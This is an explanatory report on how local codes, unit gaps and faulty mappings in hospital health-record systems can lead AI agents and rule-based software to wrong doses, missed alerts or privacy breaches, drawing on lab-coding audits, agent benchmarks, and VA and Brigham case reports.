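# Risks of AI agents acting on poorly documented clinical data systems

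## How hospital systems record meaning, and what an AI agent can do in them

Hospitals keep patient data in an electronic health record (EHR), the software staff use to look up results, write notes and place orders. The words on the screen have codes behind them. A doctor reads "potassium", but the program that warns of a dangerous potassium level looks for a code such as 2823-3, and if the result has a different code, no warning appears. Many codes are local, meaning that one institution created them for its own use, and often nobody has written down exactly what they mean. People who work with the system every day can manage without documentation because they already know the codes' meanings.

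AI agents lack that knowledge unless somebody supplies it. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to look things up and take actions over several steps, and EHR vendors are now building them into hospital software. An agent's misunderstanding of the data can become a safety breach (a wrong dose, a missed test) or a privacy breach (a disclosure to someone who should not have the information). Working out when this happens requires some background on how clinical data gets its meaning, how it later loses that meaning, and what hospitals allow an agent to do.

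### One potassium result, from analyser to shared record

Doctors use a patient's potassium level to decide on treatment, because too much or too little potassium disturbs the heart. An analyser measures the level and sends the result to the laboratory information system, the laboratory's own database. In *Analysis of laboratory data transmission between two healthcare institutions*, Luu, Campbell and colleagues (2024) followed nine tests along this route, including the metabolic panel, which contains potassium. They created the same simulated patient in the EHRs of the University of Nebraska Medical Center and Children's Health in Dallas, and compared what each system displayed. In Nebraska, where they could also inspect the internal messages, the analysers and the laboratory system communicated through a local, non-standard dictionary, so the result's first name was a local one.

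Local names look like this: Huntsville Hospital Laboratory lists potassium as HHA224, and the Government of Newfoundland and Labrador's *Potassium* entry has the mnemonic POTAS. Both catalogues also give the standard code, 2823-3. The laboratory adds a unit and a reference range, the span of values it counts as normal, and these differ more than the shared code suggests. Huntsville's range for anyone older than 11 months is 3.5 to 5.0 mmol/L, and a value above 6.0 is critical. At St. Luke's Laboratory the range is 3.5 to 5.1 mEq/L and the critical limit 6.2. A potassium of 6.1 is therefore an emergency at one laboratory and merely high at the other. (The two units happen to give the same number, since a potassium ion carries a single charge. For calcium, with two charges, the number would double.)

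Next the laboratory system sends the result to the EHR in an interface message, usually in the version 2 format of HL7, the main standards body for health data. One segment of the message, called OBR, is a header for the whole panel, and each single result follows in a segment called OBX. HL7's *Observation Reporting* leaves the choice of coding system open and recalls that institutions "tended to invent their own unique code systems". It also assumes that the meaning of each code sits in master tables, which usually belong to the sending application, outside the message. In the field list that HL7 publishes for OBX, an identifier is compulsory and a unit is optional. The EHR vendor Elation Health has similar rules for its own interface: the local test identifier, its description and the value must be present, while the LOINC code, unit and reference range may be missing. On these fields,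 both of the following simplified lines would pass:

```
OBX | HHA224 Potassium                | 5.4 |        |
OBX | HHA224 Potassium, LOINC 2823-3  | 5.4 | mmol/L | 3.5-5.0
```

EHR displays can hide some of the information that arrives with a result. Elation shows the reference range only when the user hovers over the value. Luu and colleagues describe a spreadsheet-like results view that hides units and ranges by default. The analytical method never reached the EHR display in either hospital, and treating clinicians cannot access the laboratory system, where they might have found it.

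Other programs, AI agents among them, mostly read the result through FHIR, the current standard format and web interface for health records. HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide* contains an example potassium record, which in shortened form reads:

```
Observation
  status:          final
  code:            Potassium, Blood
  patient:         Amy Shaw
  effective:       2005-07-05
  value:           5.4 mmol/L
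  specimen:        serum
  reference range: 3.5 - 5.5 mmol/L
  interpretation:  normal
```

This record is well filled in, and the range matters because the same 5.4 would be high by the limits of Huntsville or St. Luke's. But HL7's *Resource Observation* requires only the status and the code. Value, specimen and range are optional, and LOINC is only an example of a coding system one might use. HL7 leaves stricter rules to "profiles", which countries and organisations write for their own purposes.

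Timestamps can also be misread. FHIR separates the effective time, when staff took the sample, from the issued time, when the result became available. Suppose a nurse draws blood at 6:00, the patient receives potassium at 8:00 and the result appears at 9:30. Anyone who reads only the issued time will think the result shows the effect of the treatment.

Information can also be lost at the last step, when one hospital sends results to another. When Luu and colleagues sent results between Nebraska and Dallas, the specimen source was missing from the receiving hospital's laboratory tab, although it remained in a narrative summary elsewhere in the same EHR. The exchange platform also gave each result an arbitrary order number that did not match the original. US federal rules require a laboratory to report units and, where appropriate, specimen source, but they cover only the path from the laboratory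 to the first system downstream, not exchange between hospitals.

### Standard terminologies, mappings and value sets

A standard terminology is a shared code list. Luu and colleagues explain the roles of different standards by treating a laboratory result as a question with an answer. LOINC codes identify the question (which test?), SNOMED CT codes identify answers given in words, such as "negative", and UCUM provides a standard notation for units when the answer is a number. RxNorm covers drugs, and ICD-10 covers diagnoses.

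Each LOINC code identifies a narrowly defined measurement. The entry for 2823-3, LOINC's *Potassium [Moles/volume] in Serum or Plasma*, breaks the code into six parts: the substance (potassium), the property measured (moles per volume), the timing (a single point), the sample (serum or plasma), the scale (a quantity) and the method, which is blank here. If one part changes, so does the code. A laboratory that reports potassium by mass needs 22760-3, and would report the 5.4 mmol/L above as 211 mg/L, based on potassium's atomic weight of 39.10. Labels are less precise than codes. For example, LOINC's consumer name for 2823-3 is "Potassium, Blood", though the code does not cover whole blood.

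A mapping is a table or rule that matches a local code to a standard code. FHIR can hold the mapping in a separate table, or a record can carry both codes. In HL7's example, a test result has the SNOMED CT code for "negative" next to the laboratory's own code, NEG. Keeping both codes in the record lets anyone who doubts the mapping see the original code.

These mappings are hard to make because the information needed to choose a LOINC code is rarely all in one field, as Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson (2026) point out in *Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units*. The sample type may be in the order, the unit in the result, and whether the patient was fasting in another test of the same panel. If any of these is missing, the person or program doing the mapping has to guess.

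Decision support rules, which warn, remind or calculate from coded data in the EHR, usually refer to value sets rather than single codes. A value set is a list of codes that a rule treats as one thing, and lists with similar names differ. The "serum potassium" set in HL7's *Potential Drug-Drug Interaction (PDDI) Clinical Decision Support* includes a code for potassium in whole blood and another for potassium inside red blood cells, where the concentration is many times higher than in serum. Clinical Architecture's *Potassium, Bld/Ser/Plas* (2023) has six codes and omits the red-cell one. Both sets mix codes for moles with codes for mass, so a rule that compares a result with 5.5 without checking its unit would go wrong on some valid results.

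### Four kinds of poor documentation

"Poorly documented" covers four different situations here.

1. A local code has no description, or none that connects it to a standard. HHA224 means nothing without the Huntsville catalogue. A milder form turned up when Lee, Bach and colleagues (2025), in *FHIR-AgentBench*, tested agents on real intensive-care records. Asked about a patient's respiratory rate, an agent searched for the LOINC code 9279-1. The hospital data had the measurement under 220210, with a readable label but no LOINC code. The agent reported that no such observation existed.

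2. A mapping is wrong. This is a mapping error: the local code points to a standard code with a different meaning, so that valid-looking data says something false. Luu and colleagues found that Children's Health had filed its high-sensitivity troponin test, a marker of heart damage, under the LOINC code for the ordinary version. Nothing about the record looks broken. A search for high-sensitivity results will miss it, and a search for ordinary ones will return numbers that belong on another scale.

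3. A unit is missing, or somebody has assumed it. For D-dimer, a test used to rule out blood clots, the two hospitals share a correct LOINC code, but Nebraska reports nanograms with a limit of 500 and Dallas reports micrograms with a limit of 0.50. Strip the unit from a Dallas result of 2.0, four times the limit, and it looks like 2 against 500. Software can fill such gaps by plausibility. The method of Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson does this for research data, and when two readings of a unit both give plausible values it picks the one closer to the median. That is reasonable across billions of records. For a single patient it is a bet on being typical, and very ill patients are not.

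4. A convention exists only in the heads of staff. Take a dialysis unit that types "pre" or "post" into the body-site field, because the EHR offers no better place to say whether blood was drawn before or after treatment. Or dummy patients: the one that Luu and colleagues set up had a name, a birth date and clinically alarming results, and only the people involved knew that nobody was ill. Cancelled orders are another case. HL7's guidance is to set the status of an abandoned test to "cancelled" and give the reason. A ward that instead leaves the order active and writes "not needed" in the comment has a working system, as long as everyone reads the comment.

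The first kind tends to produce an empty answer, which might prompt a second look, while wrong mappings and assumed units produce an answer that looks complete. Staff conventions are the hardest to repair from outside, because checking codes against a standard won't reveal that a ward uses a field for something else.

### How an agent queries and changes the record

An agent works in a loop. A clinician states a task, and the surrounding software passes it to the language model with a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer. *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford test environment built from 100 de-identified patient records, lets the agent request data, submit a change or finish in each round. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues,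 2026) has fewer but longer tasks and gives agents 14 tools. Nine search the record, four create orders, appointments or messages, and one saves files. A task takes 27 tool calls on average, so the agent has many occasions to pick a code.

A query for recent potassium results, in simplified form, is one line:

```
GET Observation?patient=S123&code=2823-3&date=ge2026-12-01
```

The agent requests every observation on patient S123 with the code 2823-3 since 1 December. The system returns only records with exactly that code, so the agent cannot tell from an empty reply alone whether the patient never had the test or the result is under another code. In one PhysicianBench run, an agent searched a patient's diagnoses for E27.4 and got no results, although the record listed adrenal insufficiency under E27.40. The agent had seen the longer code earlier in an unfiltered list.

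A write action is a request that changes the record. One of the MedAgentBench tasks is to check the latest potassium and, if it is below a threshold, order replacement: 10 mEq by mouth for every 0.1 that the value falls short of 3.5. For a patient at 3.1 the shortfall is 0.4, which makes 40 mEq:

```
POST MedicationRequest
  status:   active
  patient:  S123
  drug:     potassium chloride, oral
  dose:     40 mEq, once
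```

The arithmetic is trivial, but the agent has to be sure that 3.1 is the latest potassium value. The benchmark helps considerably by supplying the LOINC code for potassium, the product code for the drug and the dosing rule along with the task. Other tasks include this hospital's code for magnesium, "MG". Jiang and colleagues make the hospital's EHR administrators responsible for maintaining such notes, because many hospitals have their own configurations, but in a poorly documented system the notes are missing or wrong.

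### Levels of authority

How much damage a wrong reading can do depends on what the agent may do with it. Five levels are worth keeping apart:

| Level | What takes effect | Potassium example |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Nothing changes in the record | Fetch the latest result |
| Draft | A text exists, which a person can use or discard | Write a note recommending replacement |
| Pended order | Nothing, until an authorised clinician signs | Prepare the order for 40 mEq |
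| Signed order | Pharmacy and ward act on it | Place the order outright |
| Change to system configuration | The EHR treats later patients differently | Edit the value set behind the potassium warning |

In FHIR, the only difference between a pended order and a signed one can be whether its status is "draft" or "active". Values that an agent files directly in the chart, such as a blood pressure, belong with signed orders because other people and programs rely on them immediately. Jiang and colleagues suggest uses for agents at both ends of the table. They imagine an agent that queues antibiotics for a physician to review and sign, and they also list EHR configuration among the possible jobs for agents.

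Commercial products are moving along this scale. *Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent for Nurses Expands Inpatient EHR Automation* (Pennic, 2026) describes an agent that combines voice search and summaries with bedside charting in discrete fields. Landi (2026) reported in October, in *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*, that Epic, whose EHR both of Luu's hospitals use, now lets its agents perform tasks in other companies' applications. Epic is also exploring agents for routine visits (Diaz, 2026). An Epic executive quoted in *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027* (Deans, 2026) promised to let outside agents connect in 2027, but she did not specify which clinical functions they would reach, so their level of authority is still open.

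Brendan Keeler, an interoperability specialist on the same panel, noted that software that operates the user's screen can sometimes reach more of a workflow than the official interface allows. Such an agent has to read what the screen displays, and some results views hide the unit until someone hovers over the number.

### From misreading to breach

Suppose a laboratory replaces its analyser, and new potassium results arrive under a local code that nobody has yet mapped to the standard code, 2823-3. Monday's value of 3.1 has the standard code, but Tuesday's value of 4.6 has only the local one. An agent requests the latest 2823-3 result, receives 3.1 and calculates a dose of 40 mEq for a patient who no longer needs any. If the agent can only read or draft, the result is a wrong sentence in a note, which is harmful only if someone acts on it. If it can pend an order, preventing the error depends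 on whether the signing clinician sees Tuesday's value. If it can sign the order itself, it causes a medication error. If it can also edit the configuration and limits the potassium warning to 2823-3, later patients with dangerous results under the new code get no alert.

An agent can breach privacy without changing any data, just by opening the wrong patient's record. The harder case is when it discloses data it is allowed to read. For example, a clinic might mark confidential notes about teenagers with a local note type that staff know never to share with parents. PhysicianBench includes a tool for sending free-text messages to a specified recipient. If an agent with that tool were asked to send the family a summary of the visit, it could include the confidential note without exceeding its permissions.

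## Audits of codes, units and mappings

*Gaps and Similarities in Research Use LOINC Codes* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that estimates of how many laboratory tests carry the wrong standard code range from 4% to 41%. The estimates vary partly because hospitals differ and partly because auditors measure errors differently. Some auditors count codes while others count results, and some check whether a code is false while others check only whether it is the one an expert or a manufacturer would have picked.

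### A hand check of 884 tests

The lowest figure comes from three US institutions with long experience of LOINC. *Correctness of Voluntary LOINC Mapping for Laboratory Tests in Three Large Institutions*, by Lin, Vreeman and colleagues, used 2007 data from ARUP Laboratories (a national reference laboratory), Intermountain Healthcare (a hospital group) and the Regenstrief Institute, which runs a regional data exchange in Indiana. Together they had mapped 9,027 local tests to 3,669 LOINC codes. The researchers sampled a tenth of those codes, covering 884 tests, and compared each test with its code part by part.

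They had little documentation. For each test, they saw the local name and a statistical profile with the average value, the spread, the unit and any coded answers. A profile can settle some questions. If two tests are both named "red blood cells", but one gives values around 1,500 per cubic millimetre and the other gives values in the millions, the first is from spinal fluid and the second from blood.

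Of the 884 tests, 40 (4.5%) had wrong mappings. Four of these had codes for something unrelated. One institution listed "EPI CELL-UR" (epithelial cells in urine) twice, and both entries had the code for epinephrine (adrenaline) in urine. A cannabinoid test had a code for a bacterial culture. The other 36 tests had an error in at least one of the six parts of the code.

The 4.5% error rate is probably optimistic. All three institutions were founding members of the LOINC committee, so their staff knew the system about as well as anyone. The reviewers also often couldn't tell whether a mapping was right. For 562 of the 880 tests (64%), neither the name nor the profile revealed the specimen, so they marked that part "unknown", which did not count as an error. Where they could judge the specimen, they found 8 errors in 318 tests. The 64% may matter more for AI agents than the 4.5%, because an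 agent that sees only a local name and some past values is in the same position as the reviewers.

### Counting codes and counting results

McDonald, Baik and colleagues (2023) reported a much larger audit in *Mis-mappings between a producer's quantitative test codes and LOINC codes*. They used software and manual review to assess 179.5 million results from 3,029 quantitative tests at two members of PCORnet, a US research network in which health systems copy their EHR data into a shared format. Of these results, 4.6% (about 8 million) had the wrong LOINC code. The error rate was 0.4% in chemistry and 7.5% in haematology, which includes blood counts. About half of the errors were in the property part of the code (mass or moles, for instance).

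The 4.6% does not confirm the earlier 4.5%, because the two figures measure different things. Lin and colleagues calculated an unweighted rate, in which a test that a laboratory runs twice a year counts as much as potassium. McDonald and colleagues calculated both unweighted and weighted rates, and their 4.6% is weighted by the number of results for each test.

A hypothetical hospital with 100 local tests shows how much the two can differ. Ten of the tests are common, with 9,100 results a year each, and ninety are rare, with 100 each, for a total of 100,000 results.

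| Tests with a wrong mapping | Unweighted rate (share of tests) | Weighted rate (share of results) |
|---|---|---|
| Nine rare tests | 9% | 0.9% |
| One common test | 1% | 9.1% |

Real laboratories are about as lopsided as this. In a companion paper, *A Characterization of Local LOINC Mapping for Laboratory Tests* (2010), Lin, Vreeman and colleagues found that 200 mapped tests accounted for more than 70% of all results at Intermountain and at the largest Regenstrief site. They also measured coverage, the share of local codes that have any LOINC code, right or wrong. At Regenstrief, 79% of local codes had one, but 88% of results did. The figures were 44% and 59% at ARUP, and both were 78% at Intermountain. Staff at Regenstrief and ARUP had evidently mapped the common tests first. If staff also check the common tests more carefully, which seems likely, the unweighted error rate will usually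 be higher than the weighted one.

Which rate applies to an agent depends on its task. The error rate will be roughly the weighted rate for an agent that fetches routine blood results, and closer to the unweighted rate for one that looks for an unusual antibody. Neither rate is an independent chance of error on each query, because a mapping is a fixed entry in a table. If a hospital has the wrong code for platelets, the error affects every patient there until someone corrects it, while the same query may never fail at another hospital.

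### When a mismatch is not an error

The highest figure, 41%, comes from *Encoding laboratory testing data* (Cholan, Pappas and colleagues, 2022), which compared the LOINC codes used at five US medical centres with the codes that three test manufacturers recommend for the same tests. The codes differed for 136 of 331 tests.

One centre accounts for 108 of the 136 tests that differed. That centre did not give the exact models of its instruments, so the comparison there was less precise. Without it, 28 of 132 tests (21%) differed, and at one centre all 29 agreed. However, Cholan and colleagues had chosen centres with strong IT departments, and an average hospital might do worse.

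Many of the differences are also defensible. One centre filed prolactin, a hormone, under a code that leaves the method blank, while the manufacturer's code specifies an immunoassay. Both codes are correct, but the manufacturer's is more precise. Two centres coded urea nitrogen, a kidney test, as a mass, while the manufacturer listed it in moles. US laboratories normally report this test in milligrams, so the centres probably had the better code for their own results. For urine calcium, one centre used the code for a 24-hour collection. The manufacturer could not have known how the urine was collected, since the analyser receives only a tube of it.

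Other cases are harder to excuse, such as one centre's use of a code for a measured amount where the manufacturer's code was for a yes-or-no answer. Some catalogues also contained codes that LOINC had retired or that were never LOINC codes. The draft *LIDR White Paper* from SHIELD, a public-private initiative to standardise US laboratory data, says that the comparison did not assess correctness and that a less specific code may not be wrong. The 41% is therefore a rate of disagreement.

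An auditor may find it reasonable for a hospital to keep prolactin results under 2842-3 when the manufacturer's code is 20568-2, but an agent that searches only for the manufacturer's code will miss those results.

Park and colleagues dealt with the problem by having a panel of 17 clinical pathologists and two terminology experts decide which codes were acceptable. The panel reviewed 962 codes for 162 common tests from seven Korean university hospitals. It accepted 82.3% of them, judging 635 to be the best available and another 157 to be second-best but usable. If it had accepted only the best codes, the failure rate would have risen from 18% to 34%. For 51 of the 162 tests, the panel had to name several best codes, mostly because the test's name left out the unit or did not make clear whether the result was a number or a yes or no.

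Some of the rejected codes are serious errors. One hospital's test for the "little c" blood group antigen had the code for "big C", a different antigen, and both matter when choosing blood for a transfusion. A hepatitis A test for IgM antibodies, which point to a recent infection, had the code for IgG antibodies, which can remain for life. Other errors are minor, such as using codes that LOINC discourages. The hospitals used these codes for research, not patient care, and only two of the seven had a written procedure for mapping, so laboratories that exchange coded results daily may do better. They may not be much better, since SHIELD cites a US survey in which laboratories chose the right code for clotting and heart tests 80.4% of the time.

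The two hand-checked audits also recorded which part of the code was wrong. Their counts are not directly comparable, because one audit counted errors in individual tests and the other counted distinct wrong codes.

| Part of the code | Lin and colleagues, errors in 880 tests | Park and colleagues, 114 wrong codes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substance | 14 | 38 | Thyroid-stimulating hormone under the code for an antibody to its receptor |
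| Method | 7 | 33 | Ordinary C-reactive protein under the high-sensitivity code |
| Property | 10 | 13 | A yes-or-no urine protein test under the code for a concentration |
| Specimen | 8 | 11 | Cells in spinal fluid under the code for blood |
| Timing | 0 | 6 | Chloride in a single urine sample under the 24-hour code |
| Scale, unit or other | 0 | 13 | Glucose in milligrams per day under the code for moles |

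A wrong substance is the error most likely to look odd to a human reader. The other errors leave a record with the right name and a believable number. Mappings also go out of date, so an audit only shows whether they were correct when it was done. *Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC®) Applied to Microbiology* reports that moving to a later LOINC version affected several codes in Taiwan's national microbiology project. Cholan and colleagues found local tests that had stayed in the catalogue while their meaning changed over the years.

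### Drug codes and value sets

Drugs pose their own difficulties because a code can specify the ingredient, strength, form and brand. *Assessing the harmonization of structured electronic health record data to reference terminologies* (Marsolo, Curtis and colleagues, 2024) compared each of the 200 most frequent drug names and 200 most frequent laboratory names at Mayo Clinic, Duke University and the University of Florida with the meaning of its code.

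At one site, about 50,000 records of 25,000 patients listed an intravenous phenylephrine syringe under the code for a haemorrhoid remedy, probably because some haemorrhoid remedies contain phenylephrine. Another site listed heparin, a blood thinner, under the code for lidocaine cream, one of about 70 such mismatches there that together affected some 500,000 order records and 250,000 patients. Among the laboratory tests, a chloride result had the code for creatinine in 266,000 records. Marsolo and colleagues conclude that mapping errors may not be widespread, because each of these problems affected less than 1% of the records in its category, but in datasets this large even that share can include many patients.

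Missing codes were more common than wrong ones at one of the sites. Eleven of its drug names had no code, so any search by code would miss 2.4 million orders, roughly 5% of those analysed. Coverage is easy to measure. *Implementing Taiwan National Health Insurance Quality Indicators as Clinical Quality Language* reports 98.3% coverage for 1,597 medication records, but states that this is not a measure of accuracy because no expert had checked the codes.

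Some entries were hard to audit. "Non-formulary medication" had about 6,000 different codes, and a template for hospital-made mixtures had 805. A test named only "K", with fewer than 5,000 records, had the code for a clotting time. Marsolo and colleagues list this as an error, presumably because K is the symbol for potassium. But thromboelastography, the clotting method in question, also reports a value called K, so the code could be correct, and the name alone is not enough to tell.

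These findings come from the research copy of the data, which is in PCORnet's format. Some of the errors may have been introduced during copying, and an agent would encounter those in a research database but not in the live EHR.

Marsolo and colleagues graded the problems from critical to minor by how many research studies each would spoil. Neither their audit nor the others described here checked whether a wrong code had affected a patient. Comparing a label with a definition does not show whether a warning failed to appear or whether a nurse read "heparin" on the screen and carried on as usual. Nor can the dangers be ranked by the number of errors, since the half a million mismatched drug orders at one site may have hurt nobody, while a single wrong blood group code could be fatal.

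A value set can be wrong even when every mapping is right. ONC's *"Platelet count lab test" value set contains different LOINC properties* (2023), an entry in the issue tracker of the US federal office for health IT, reports that a list for platelet counts also contained codes for mean platelet volume, the average size of a platelet. Laboratories often report both from the same blood sample. Hospitals were supposed to send one platelet result per stay for a federal quality measure, so each hospital's software in effect determined whether that result was the number of platelets or their average size.

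### Missing units and incomparable numbers

The largest body of evidence on units comes from cancer care. Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson, who work for the data company ConcertAI, examined 6.34 billion numerical results dated 2015 to 2025 from about 10 million US patients. They designated one expected unit for each of 428 LOINC codes. They found the expected unit in 73.1% of the records and no unit in 7.3%, or about 462 million.

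The remaining records, roughly a fifth, have some other unit, and much of this variation is harmless. Platelet counts in "10*9/L" and "×10(3)/mcL" are the same number in different notation, and counts in cells per microlitre only need to be divided by 1,000. Units that are wrong are more serious. The researchers found many records in which the unit had lost its prefix, so that "mg/dL" had become "g/dL". Anyone who relies on such a unit to convert a value will be out by a factor of 1,000.

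Only 125 of the 428 codes had the expected unit in at least 99% of their records. The share with the expected unit also varied by supplier, at 78.5%, 71.4% and 63.3% in the three largest sources. Codes are easy to mix up, even for people whose job is to correct them. In its worked examples, the article twice gives glucose the code 26515-7, which is for platelets, and once 1920-8, which is for a liver enzyme.

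Two results may not be comparable even when their codes and units are correct. The case report on Nebraska and Dallas shows this with values that go back to shared reference specimens. For each test, Luu and colleagues used the average that laboratories with the same instruments as each hospital had reported for one specimen. The D-dimer value was 278.7 nanograms per millilitre for Nebraska and 0.368 micrograms per millilitre for Dallas. Converted to nanograms, the Dallas value is 368, about a third higher, although the material was identical and both results had the same, correct LOINC code. An agent that put the two on one graph would show a rise caused entirely by the change of instrument.

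The ammonia results were close, but the reference ranges differed, with an upper limit of 32 in Nebraska and 46 in Dallas. HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 5.92% in Nebraska, within that hospital's range, and 5.74% in Dallas, above that hospital's limit. For this test, the LOINC codes did differ, because Nebraska was using a retired one. The metabolic panel had none of these problems, because manufacturers had calibrated their instruments against a common material. Results are therefore comparable between hospitals for some tests but not others, and the LOINC code does not indicate which.

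### How care processes shape the record

A mapping can only carry over data that somebody entered, and people enter data for particular purposes. Marsolo and colleagues separated diagnoses that clinicians had entered from diagnoses in the billing data. At one health system in 2021, 1,868 patients with chronic kidney disease had a record of metabolic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood. The diagnosis was in the billing data for 99% of these patients, but clinicians had entered it for only 3%. For anaemia, the figures were 96% and 67%.

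The researchers assume that billing staff read the rest of the chart and add the diagnoses it supports, rather than adding codes fraudulently. Both sets of codes can therefore be accurate, but an agent that reads only the codes clinicians entered would conclude that hardly any of these patients had acidosis.

Medication data has similar gaps. *Concordance Between Electronic Health Record Data and Medicare Part D Claims Data* compared EHR records with insurance claims for oral cancer drugs in 170 patients. Of 250 drugs in the claims, 74 were not in the EHR, and 32 drugs in the EHR had no claim. Some disagreement is expected, because a claim shows that a pharmacy supplied the drug, while an EHR entry may show only that a doctor prescribed it. But an agent that checked for drug interactions using only the EHR would miss those 74 drugs.

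Problems with allergy lists are more worrying, since clinicians rely on these lists when they prescribe. In Madrid, hospitals and primary care keep separate record systems. *Discrepancies and Quality of Medication Allergy Documentation* compared the two systems for 223 cases and found that they agreed, at least in part, in 76. In another 12, both systems had an allergy on record but named entirely different drugs. The allergy was recorded only in the hospital system in 94 cases, only in the primary care system in 36, and only in free text in the remaining five.

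Audits of codes do not cover free text, which makes up a large part of the record. *Level of Practice and Alignment With the European Electronic Health Record*, a survey of European health organisations, found that only 46% of the patient-summary fields and 35% of the laboratory-report fields that respondents considered important held structured data.

A coded list can also be wrong about the patient even when every code on it is correct. *Errors in medication history at hospital admission* reports a check of 6,582 prescribed drugs that found 672 errors, affecting 47% of the patients. The most common error, with 417 cases, was the omission of a drug that should have been on the list, which left no code for an auditor to check.

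## Case reports of patients put at risk by misread codes

Unlike audits, case reports start with a warning, score or dose that somebody found to be wrong, and trace the fault back through the software. The cases here involve ordinary programs with fixed rules, not AI. Most of these programs ran as written, but the data did not mean what their programmers had assumed.

Case reports can't show how often misread codes put patients at risk. Hospitals that never discover a misread code have nothing to publish, those that do discover one may not publish it, and nobody counts the codes that were read correctly. The reports are useful for their detail, particularly on how long each fault lasted and how it was discovered.

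### One identifier for several drugs

In October 2020 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) began replacing its own EHR with a commercial one from Cerner, now Oracle Health. By mid-2022 five sites had the new system, while 166 medical centres still used the old one. Veterans can go to any VA hospital, so the two systems shared prescriptions through a central database, the Health Data Repository.

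*Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* (2024), a report by the VA's Office of Inspector General (OIG), reconstructs what went wrong. Every drug at the VA has its own number. When a doctor at a site using the new EHR prescribes a drug, the EHR sends this number to the repository. If a doctor at a site using the old EHR later prescribes something else for the same patient, the old EHR fetches the number and checks the two drugs for interactions and duplication. It checks for allergies in a similar way.

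The error was in the message instructions that Oracle Health had coded. Whenever the VA's mail-order pharmacy, which fills about 80% of outpatient prescriptions, processed two or more prescriptions together, different drugs reached the repository under the same number. Only the repository's copy was wrong; the new EHR still had the correct data, and patients received the right pills. If a veteran received a blood thinner and a vitamin together, and both arrived in the repository as the vitamin, a doctor at an old site could prescribe a drug that is dangerous with blood thinners and see no warning.

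The fault was discovered because it also caused the opposite mistake. On 31 March 2023, a doctor at an old site received an interaction warning for two drugs that staff there knew do not interact. VA specialists traced the fault the same day, and Oracle Health corrected the software on 7 April, almost two and a half years after the first site had gone live. Testing had missed the fault because the test plan covered sending data to the repository, but not whether the data was still accurate when the old EHR read it.

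The correction applied only to new prescriptions. About 120,000 patients still had wrong numbers in the repository. The VA asked Oracle Health to resend the data, then withdrew the request in November 2023, reasoning that VA prescriptions expire after a year and the last wrong entry would therefore lapse by April 2024. Until then, doctors at the old sites were supposed to replace the automatic check with a manual one that took several steps. VA leaders could not confirm that staff had received this instruction or were following it, and one of them pointed out that many veterans take 10 to 20 or more drugs.

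The best-known figure for this case, 250,000 veterans, counts people who might have been exposed to any of several faults, not only the wrong drug numbers. While tracing those numbers, the VA found other faults in the same connection, including missing prescriptions and allergy warnings that failed to appear. It could not tell whose data these faults had damaged, so it counted everyone who had a prescription (190,000) or a recorded allergy (126,000) at a new site, subtracting the 68,000 who had both to avoid counting them twice. A narrower group of about 67,000 people had wrong drug numbers and a prescription from an old site, and the VA did not know whether any of them had come to harm.

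One of the other faults did harm a patient, according to testimony to Congress in Case (2024), *Statement of Deputy Inspector General David Case*. The patient had adrenal insufficiency and depended on prednisone, a steroid that replaces a hormone the body no longer makes. A doctor at a new site had renewed the prescription, but the renewal was not visible at the old site, where the patient entered a rehabilitation programme. A pharmacist and then a nurse practitioner reviewed the medication list, where the prednisone appeared to be a course that had ended months before. By the fifth day the patient was behaving strangely and asked for prednisone, but a nurse said it was not on the list. The patient then found the active prescription on their phone and went to an emergency room.

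The inspectors also found a failure in which every code was correct. Nurses at the Columbus site clicked a button labelled "complete" to show that they had finished reviewing a patient's drugs, but the button made the drug order inactive without notifying the prescriber. The nurses unintentionally cancelled more than 1,000 orders for nearly 550 patients. An AI agent that operates the screen would see the same label and could make the same mistake.

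VA OIG now lists all nine of its recommendations from this inspection as implemented. It closed the recommendation on notifying patients in November 2024, the one on correcting the data in February 2025, the one on reviewing patients for harm in May 2025, and the last two that August. The listing doesn't include the number of patients harmed. In January 2026, the VA had still not fully implemented 32 OIG recommendations while preparing to resume installing the new system (Nextgov, *VA watchdog lists EHR modernization as a major management challenge*, 2026). *VA deploys Oracle EHR to 3 medical centers in Indiana* (Hughes, 2026) reports the August installations. The old and new systems will have to exchange data until the last hospital has switched. In November, a former Oracle employee alleged that the company had laid her off for warning of unresolved clinical problems (Oliverio, *Safety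 warnings went unresolved during VA health record modernization, former employee claims*, 2026). The VA's health service is also using generative AI, and the OIG found that it has no formal way to track the risks (FEDagent, *VA Watchdog Flags Patient Safety Risks from AI Use*).

### A new code under an old rule

A much smaller change had a similar effect at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, which Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) describe in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*. Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeat, often disturbs the thyroid. The hospital's EHR therefore had a decision support rule, here in simplified form:

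```
IF    the patient has had drug code 40 for at least 1 year
AND   there is no thyroid test from the last year
THEN  suggest a thyroid test
```

In November 2009 the hospital's internal code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the reminder rule. Patients already taking the drug kept the old code, so their reminders continued. New patients had the new code, but the rule would not have produced a reminder for them in the first year anyway. After that, the number of reminders fell gradually as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and new patients started it, so no sudden drop revealed the fault.

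Wright found the fault by accident in February 2013, while demonstrating the system with this reminder as his example. The reminder did not appear for test patients who should have triggered it. It took a day to fix the rule by adding the second code.

The team then plotted how many times each of the hospital's 201 active alerts appeared per day and found three more failures, two of which users had already reported.

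| Alert | What had gone wrong | What users saw | Duration | Alerts shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test with amiodarone | Drug code changed | Fewer reminders | 39 months | 23,519, with 33,293 expected |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Stray conditions in the rule | No reminders | 850 days | About 176,700 too few |
| All reminders | Software upgrade | A mammogram reminder for a two-month-old boy, among others | A few days | 1,240,017, with 380,835 expected |
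| Aspirin or a similar drug for heart disease | List of such drugs came back empty | Reminders for patients who already took one | 19 days | 94,343, with 24,751 expected |

The expected numbers are estimates based on how often each alert normally appears. They are counts of alerts, not patients, since the same alert can appear several times for one person.

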